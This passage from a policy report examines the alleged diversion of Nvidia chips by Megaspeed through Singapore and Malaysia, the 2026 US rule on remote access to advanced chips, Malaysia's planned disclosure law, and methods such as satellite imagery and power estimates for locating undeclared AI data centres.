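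It's unclear how well the ban worked. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, but Tom's Hardware reported that it ended all its Nvidia purchases by mid-2025 and dropped plans to buy another $3.2 billion of systems. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary, and that Commerce has not addressed this. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* cites trade records showing that a shipment of Nvidia circuit boards reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025. A server maker may have been filling an old order, but the shipment arrived five months after Nvidia's decision.

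### What an end-use check can establish

BIS described the June visit to Singapore as an end-use check. The agents could question people and read documents there, but they could not count hardware that was in Malaysia, Indonesia or somewhere else. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) explains that the companies Singapore was investigating had sent their servers through the city to Malaysia without bringing them onto the local market.

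Even inspectors who visit the right building can't tell whether chips are missing unless they know how many the company bought and see all its sites within a short time. They can record which servers are present that day, but the owner may move them the following week. In December 2025, Megaspeed nevertheless defended itself by saying that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had all made visits or reviews that found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The ministry replied eleven months later that its visits were routine monitoring and had cleared nobody.

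Inspectors can also be deceived, as US prosecutors allege happened in a separate case over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. They say that Super Micro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent many of them on to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) places that company in Bangkok, and Epoch AI thinks it is not Megaspeed.

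### Megaspeed loses its largest site

A landlord acted against Megaspeed nine months before the US government did. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders that another cloud provider, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed at its Malaysian site. Bridge gave no reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). The most likely reason is financial, since Bridge was seeking billions of dollars in new loans and a tenant under criminal investigation in the United States makes lenders nervous.

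The removal deprived Megaspeed of its best premises and made the chips harder to track. Nvidia had seen vast numbers of servers at Bridge's facilities in the autumn of 2025. Nobody has said publicly where they went, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had known about the change. The count of 86,000 therefore describes the sites as they were in 2025, and an inspector repeating it would first have to find the servers.

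### The Entity List and its reach

The US government can put a company on the Entity List without proving a crime. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The crated servers, the import figures and the unclear ownership would probably have met that standard in 2025. Unlike the no-sell list, which bound only Nvidia, a listing then would have bound every seller of US-controlled goods.

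Commerce has not explained why it waited. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 13 November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen". A committee of several departments is supposed to decide on additions by majority vote (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). If the four agencies he meant all sat on it, they could have outvoted Commerce, so perhaps the proposal never came to a vote. The delay also fits a wider pattern, since Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and the administration had reportedly held back more than 100 other names to avoid raising tensions with China.

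Publicity probably prompted the Commerce Department to finally list Megaspeed. In early November 2026 news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), and that some US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. None of this was evidence about the chips, but members of Congress began asking why Megaspeed could still buy American technology. Commerce listed the company about two weeks later, together with Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, three other affiliates and Alibaba's Apex.

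McGuire argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and US export law covers foreign-made goods only under specific rules. When Commerce listed Chinese companies over AI chips, it had usually added a marking called Footnote 4, which extends the law to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. It did not add this marking for Megaspeed or its affiliates.

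Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees. A separate rule already covers the most advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and exporting them to Malaysia and its neighbours had required a licence since 19 November. A company on the Entity List can expect BIS to refuse it a licence. On this reading, which seems better, the listing cuts Megaspeed off from new advanced chips, but the missing footnote leaves a narrower loophole for slower chips, networking equipment and other foreign-made hardware.

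Neither reading affects the chips that Megaspeed already owns. The listing may make spare parts harder to get, but it doesn't require anyone to switch a server off or hand it over. Malaysia's investment authority went further the next day, saying it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to house, lease space to or serve the listed companies. If operators follow that advice, Megaspeed will have nowhere in Malaysia to run its chips and a strong reason to sell or move them.

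### Singapore's investigation

Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025. *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (The Star, 2025) reported that an anonymous tip about servers bound for Malaysia had started a wider police investigation. No foreign government had asked for the investigation, which covered several companies, including Megaspeed.

According to CNA, Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the joint visit. By then Singapore's police had been investigating the company for four months, and the US Commerce Department had been investigating it for at least half a year. The police took Huang's passport that day so that she could not leave.

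Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so the police needed an offence under Singapore law. They investigated whether the companies had made false declarations, for instance by naming Malaysia as the destination of servers that were going elsewhere. To prove this, they needed records from the servers' countries of origin and final destination. Super Micro, which the police considered relevant, gave them limited cooperation. Singapore asked the US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and from September repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI, but it says it has received little.

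Washington may have held back information because prosecutors were presumably already preparing their case against Super Micro employees, whom they charged in March 2026, and prosecutors seldom share evidence before bringing charges. That reason was weaker once the charges were filed, but in April 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the United States had still not shared any information about Singaporean involvement in the case (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

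In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence against Huang over the suspected false declarations. They returned her passport on the 26th, and she left the same day. Singapore gave her a stern warning for misleading the police about her role and barred her from coming back. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

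The law itself allows serious charges. In a separate case over 917 servers, Singapore has charged five people and six companies, and fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison. The main thing the police lacked against Huang was information held by other countries. The United States wanted to know where Megaspeed's chips had gone, but it apparently did little to help Singapore, the one government that was holding the company's chief executive.

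### Malaysia's changing position

Malaysia had jurisdiction over most of the hardware and moved more slowly. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had received neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request, and so was not investigating Speedmatrix. On 13 November the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there was no indication that anyone had.

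These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can check a possibility it considers unlikely. But the shift took three days and followed heavy publicity. Malaysia had much to lose. Data centres made up almost 44 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stopped.

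Whether anyone broke Malaysian law depends partly on when any chips left the country. Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips only since July 2025. Megaspeed had made most of its purchases by mid-May. If some of the chips left for China in May or June, whoever sent them may have broken US law without needing a Malaysian permit. A false customs declaration would have been an offence at any time.

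Importing AI chips still requires no permit, and in November 2026 data centres had no duty to reveal who used them. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that on 30 November Johari asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers to the government. Without its own record of who owns the chips, the ministry is badly placed to notice when some of them leave the country. Malaysia is now drafting a disclosure law. The article also reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop re-exports. This seems to conflict with the export permit rule, unless officials meant that they could not enforce it.

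### The server rack in Shanghai

Journalists have publicly traced only two pieces of restricted equipment in the affair to China, a rack and a smaller server at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shanghai Shuoyao, which had pledged the rack and its 72 Blackwell chips as collateral, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Another firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had used the server to obtain finance from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026).

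The borrowers had little reason to hide the equipment, because the US ban is not Chinese law, and good reason to describe it exactly. A lender who takes a machine as security wants to know which machine it is, so that the borrower cannot pledge it twice. The $14 million loan was surprisingly large. At the Aolani deal's prices, a 72-chip rack costs about $5 million. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the normal price, according to Epoch AI, but even then one rack would not cover the loan, so the bank may have had other security.

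Bloomberg had traced the rack's serial number as far as its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte. On 30 November Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack in late 2025 as a sample for a Malaysian customer, with all the required export permits and under a contract that prohibited resale. It did not name the customer, but said it was not one of the seven companies Washington had just listed, according to Newsbricks (2026).

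If Gigabyte is right, the rack did not come from the chips that Megaspeed is known to have imported, so it accounts for none of the gap. Even if it had, it would account for only 72 chips out of 50,000. The site is linked to Megaspeed through Alice Huang, who, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin, controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Shanghai Kezhan. In 2024 Megaspeed told investors about a large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area", and a Chinese company with the same branding advertised jobs near the Shanghai site that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips. These are good reasons to investigate the site, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent any hardware there.

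The rack reached Shanghai within about a year, which disproves Jensen Huang's claim that such racks were too big to smuggle.

The rack should also be much easier for Malaysia to investigate than the missing 50,000 chips. The permit rule was in force by late 2025, so whoever sent the rack out of Malaysia needed the trade ministry's permission, and the ministry can check its files. Gigabyte has asked the buyer to explain and says it will stop deliveries if it confirms a breach of contract. It had meanwhile sent the same customer a few more small shipments, and the listing of 23 November did not cover that customer.

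## Rules for rented computing power in the United States and Malaysia, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent the same chip in Malaysia. Renting abroad supplied a little over a fifth of China's AI computing capacity that year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. On 19 November the United States began requiring a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Malaysia is planning a rule that would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and controlled chips.

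### Why export controls missed rented chips

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or hands over. When a company in Hangzhou rents a server in Johor, the server stays there with its owner. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet and gets a trained model back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

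In October 2023 BIS required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if they were for a company headquartered in China. In May 2026 it confirmed that the rule still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. But the 2023 rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

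Chinese companies made heavy use of this gap. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been shifting AI training to Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere since April 2025, when the United States restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market (cited in Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). A data centre executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

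In May 2025 BIS warned exporters to be suspicious of cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers, since the models might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS could also have included conditions on remote access in the export licences it granted, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it had not historically done so.

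### How much of China's computing is rented

The Institute for Progress put China's computing power in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. Rented capacity is thus about 22 per cent of the total, which also includes chips made in China, legal imports and smuggled chips. SANA, the Syrian state news agency, gives 23 per cent and places three quarters of the rented capacity in South-East Asia. It credits these figures to a "Freedom Institute", probably a mistranslation of "Institute for Progress".

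SANA also reports the institute's figures for Chinese-made chips, so subtraction gives a rough figure for imports and smuggling together:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Imported or smuggled (by subtraction) | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |

The 2027 column fits the institute's statement that American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of China's capacity that year. The institute made its forecast before the new US rule, so the predicted near-tripling of rented capacity is a rough estimate of the growth the rule might prevent.

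All of these numbers are uncertain, because rental contracts and smugglers' records are private. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also puts the rented share at roughly a fifth. In April 2026, before it adopted a new model of China's supply, the newsletter had put the share at more than a third. In ChinaTalk's view, renting matters more for the most advanced work, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The newsletter estimates that rented chips provide a third of the capacity China can use to train its best models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

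### Who needs a licence

The American rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule under its own name but, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

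The rule also applies to companies that already have the chips. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not exempt American-owned data centres abroad.

BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so a separate rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips there for any purpose. The rule also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company generally needs American permission to sell these chips to another company in Malaysia. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product and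 the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will therefore have a record of new chips entering Malaysia, which the Malaysian government has lacked.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the conversion is:

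1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 H100s

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with its 758th H100, which is why news reports put the limit at about 750 chips. At 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 758 H100s draw about 0.9 megawatts. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would do so, as would four racks of the GB300, the model found in Shanghai.

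The BIS threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, but renting them 800 would cross it, whatever the site's size. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

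The new limit is low, but its exact level makes little difference to the largest deals. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia come to more than 100 times the limit. The exact level matters more to small cloud companies, which may have to investigate a customer who wants a few racks.

### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier selling to a data centre must now find out who the data centre's customers are. Under the old rules, the supplier was often safer if it didn't ask. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

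A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains or supplies models for someone inside them. The rule also counts "linked data centres", which share workloads over a network, together, so splitting a contract between two of them does not reduce the total. Suppliers must warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

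These checks would have been useful with Megaspeed, but they depend on customers answering accurately. A supplier can compare a customer's declared owners with company registries, but there may be little to compare if the customer is a British Virgin Islands company. If a customer splits its demand between two unrelated cloud companies, neither may know the total.

### Exemptions and gaps

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank products, videos or posts. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must do nothing else. Software that generates text, images, audio, video or code does not qualify. The exemption is sensible in principle, since ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos. But the same chips can train a language model at other times, and a supplier that relies only on customer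 checks would not detect it.

The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The gap is odd as security policy, though American investigators could at least demand records from a domestic company without asking another government.

### Ninety days and the penalties

Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or face future export restrictions. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS will decide case by case and expects about 100 more applications a year. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman reasonably expects it to mean more than 12 million TPP.

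BIS also now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips supplied on a Chinese company's behalf, including when that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable, and National Law Review mocks them as retroactive. The critics have the better case, because BIS itself had advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

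An operator that breaks the rule can lose its supply of chips or be put on the Entity List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. These penalties are hard to impose on a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States, so losing future chips is probably the more serious threat to most Malaysian operators. BIS also warns governments that tolerating evasion could lead to import restrictions and new licence requirements.

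The legal basis for these rules is uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over access through the internet or cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. An operator facing a penalty could argue that BIS would not have sought this power if it already had it. The argument is strongest where BIS regulates the renting itself, because BIS has much more established authority to restrict a shipment based on its known end use.

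### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained powerful AI models. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* covered that year's cloud measures alongside new controls on chips and supply chains. The proposal did not become a working requirement, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still argued that Washington needed a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the checks banks make, to enforce its existing policies.

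The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for chip exports worldwide and gave special permissions to trusted data centre companies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed it.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the new rule in one respect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill would cover some foreign access to computers inside the United States, and that cloud companies would probably need stricter customer checks to comply. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

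### Malaysia's disclosure plan

In the week before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The planned disclosure requirement also covers who operates each data centre and where it is. The requirement was not yet law as of early December.

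| | US rule | Malaysian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Chip suppliers and data centre operators outside the United States | Data centres in Malaysia |
| Main information | Who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they can use | Operator, location, electricity use and controlled chips |
| Where the information goes | Suppliers and BIS | The Malaysian government |
| Access to a building in Malaysia | Only with Malaysia's consent | Available to Malaysian officials with legal authority |

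Malaysia could check the number of chips a site declares against the power it declares. A site with 5,000 H100s should draw about 6 megawatts when they are busy. If it draws 12, the operator may also have ordinary servers, or chips it has not declared. If it draws 2, many of the chips may be idle, still in boxes or gone. Neither result would prove an offence, but either would give officials a reason to visit. If the ministry had held such records in 2025, it could have looked for Megaspeed's missing chips itself.

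The disclosures would not necessarily identify the people using the chips. An honest operator could declare every chip, pay for all its electricity and still rent the whole site to a customer whose owner nobody has checked. The American requirement would help in such a case, provided the two governments shared information.

### What the landlord can see

Different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the computers, manage their digital security and use the computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A colocation landlord usually only owns and guards the building. Its staff have no password to the tenant's servers, and the tenant's traffic is normally encrypted. Power meter readings would be much the same whether the chips were training a model for a bank in Kuala Lumpur or for a company in Beijing.

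If the tenant is a cloud company, the landlord would have to ask for its customer list, and the tenant would have commercial reasons to refuse. WilmerHale reads the US rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even an operator that had no part in importing it. A landlord might worry that the rule applies to it because it houses the tenant's servers. The duty probably falls mainly on the tenant, which decides who gets an account, but a cautious landlord will now want the lease to include a promise about customers.

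### Suspending an account or closing a building

A government can require a cloud company to identify its customers, record who used how many chips and when, and suspend an account. To suspend one, the company revokes the customer's passwords and stops its programs, which takes minutes. The customer loses its expected computing time and any work it has not copied elsewhere. The company can preserve the stored data and usage records for investigators, and its other customers notice nothing. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the company can restore the account the same day.

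These measures depend on the provider cooperating and knowing who the real customer is. A suspended customer may return under another company's name, or take a copied model elsewhere if it can find enough available chips. Suspension is useless if the provider is helping with the concealment, as US officials suspected Megaspeed of doing.

A government with authority over the building can send inspectors to count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records and find racks that appear in no account. Officials can then seize the hardware, so that no customer can use it under any name, or cut off its power. But these measures are slower and affect more people. Cutting the main supply to a colocation hall stops every tenant, so officials would do better to have the landlord disconnect only one tenant's circuits. A seizure can also destroy the work of innocent customers, as the Dutch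 raid probably did.

If officials suspect remote use, suspending the account is usually the better first step, provided the government has already ordered the company to preserve its records. When they suspect that the chips are leaving the country, they need to get into the building quickly, because a suspension would warn the owner, who would still have the hardware.

The United States can insist on customer checks and threaten to withhold chips, but only Malaysia can order a search in Johor. BIS could also require companies that receive licences under the new rule to preserve records and suspend accounts on request, but it has not said whether it will.

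### Sovereignty, privacy, cost and lost business

A Malaysian company that owns its servers and obeys Malaysian law may now need the US government's permission to choose its customers. The United States replies that the chips rely on US technology and nobody has to buy them. This argument is persuasive for future sales, since the supplier must tell the buyer about the condition, but much less so for chips that a company bought when BIS was saying that rental was not an export. Malaysia's own disclosure law would largely avoid the problem, because Malaysia would decide what to collect and share, although the US threat of import restrictions limits how freely it can choose.

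Privacy is a concern mainly because customer information passes through chip suppliers. A cloud company may not want Nvidia, which has invested in some of its competitors, to know who its customers are. The checks cover identity and ownership, and suppliers do not need to see anyone's data or models. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by having data centres report directly to officials, who would keep individual entries confidential, as the EU does with its data centre register.

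The compliance burden is harder to judge. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, advised companies to expect closer customer checks and paperwork for each transaction even before the new rule. One hundred extra licence applications a year is modest, but suppliers must also check sales that turn out to need no licence. The burden is heavier for a firm with a few racks than for large cloud companies, which already know their biggest customers well. BIS could raise the threshold several times over and still catch every deal on the scale of ByteDance's.

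Of the objections to these rules, lost business involves the most money. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the Remote Access Security Act would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as restricting its adversaries. Malaysia has more immediate worries because its data centres depend heavily on Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in the region after the new restrictions, and a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the reports are right, operators and customers began to change their plans well before the 90 days ended.

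Supporters reply that this is the purpose of the rule. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead in AI if Commerce enforces it. The newsletter has doubts about enforcement, partly because a week after BIS released the rule, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned over the Megaspeed affair.

Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose, because renting lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps them paying for American technology and leaves it with access it can withdraw later. The argument has some force, because a cloud company can log the use of a rented chip in Johor and cut it off, while nobody outside China can do that to a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia. But before November 2026 no general rule required foreign cloud companies to collect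 that information for Washington, so the US government probably saw little of it. BIS could learn more by licensing some rentals on condition that the provider keeps records and reports them. If it refuses nearly all rentals, Chinese developers will have more reason to follow DeepSeek, which is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

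## How well an undeclared AI data centre can be found

Researchers using public records and satellite images can find most AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings from above, and there is little public evidence of how well any method works against an owner who is trying to hide a site. Inspectors who know about a building still have to learn what its chips are doing. A study from October 2026 suggests that a fairly simple electricity meter could help with this, but the study relies on simulated data.

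### From a news report to a power estimate

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI knew only that some were in Madison County, so its researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised them as Amazon's because they resembled a site already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

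Building and air quality permits can give a site's exact address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But local governments differ in how much they publish, and companies change their plans. The capacity of a site's backup generators is often a good guide to its peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites the capacity is sometimes much lower than the demand.

To estimate how much power the computers use, the researchers count the cooling units in satellite images and measure their fans. They have compared the size and capacity of hundreds of cooling products, which lets them estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

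IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Its researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Where they can, they compare several sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of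 total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, which may be more than it is using. Thermal images can help show whether the site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published a satellite picture of a large bitcoin mine in Texas that showed heat from its cooling systems and substations. The picture is evidence that a thermal satellite can detect activity at a known site, but not that it can find an unknown one, because the mine was already well known.

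### How many chips have a known site or owner

Epoch AI lists 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is enough for very roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The average site draws about 157 megawatts, so the catalogue mainly covers sites much too large to overlook.

The catalogue covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026 the estimate was 46 per cent. Much of the missing capacity was therefore ordinary capacity that the researchers had not yet looked up. Epoch AI warns that obscure sites below 100 megawatts could still add up to a significant amount.

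More chips have a known owner than a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners as a group held 1.12 million and all other owners held 3.36 million. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

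Most of that last group is probably innocent. It includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is weak because it allows for a hidden cluster about as large as OpenAI's whole Stargate site in Abilene, one of the largest in Epoch AI's catalogue. As with Iraq's missing growth medium, the unaccounted-for chips are not evidence that anyone has hidden anything.

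Even the 15.7 million figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases it on company earnings, analysts and press reports, not on tracking individual chips by serial number. Manufacturers often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, which may be months before the chips reach a data centre. The ownership data also do not show which country the chips are in, or whether Google's 5 million are all in one state or spread over twenty.

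### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with satellite images of two large sites. One is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also pushed back its schedule, from a working site by the third quarter of 2025 to a finished first phase in December 2026.

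The second site is the original Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. An outside group had found a breach of a declared limit without entering the site, as a government checking an AI agreement would want to do.

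In both cases the observers knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and better suited to tracking construction at a known site. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may be in existing buildings, where there is no construction to watch.

### Clymer's satellite-image classifier

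The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier, a program that sorts buildings into data centres and others, and tested it on sites whose power capacity he knew. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

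Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the classifier recognised, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from its perfect score is. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one data centre in ten on average would still find them all about one time in eight. The four failures are also a small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test supports the view that large sites are easier to recognise, but it does not establish a sharp boundary at 10 megawatts.

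The perfect score probably also overstates how well the program would find a hidden site. Clymer could test it only on data centres that somebody had already identified, and people identify the conspicuous ones first. As far as anyone knows, none of their owners was trying to hide them from satellites. A government hiding a site would at least keep it out of the news and the public permit files, which give Epoch AI most of its leads. It might also choose a building that does not look like the examples.

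Some data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

### Searching a million buildings

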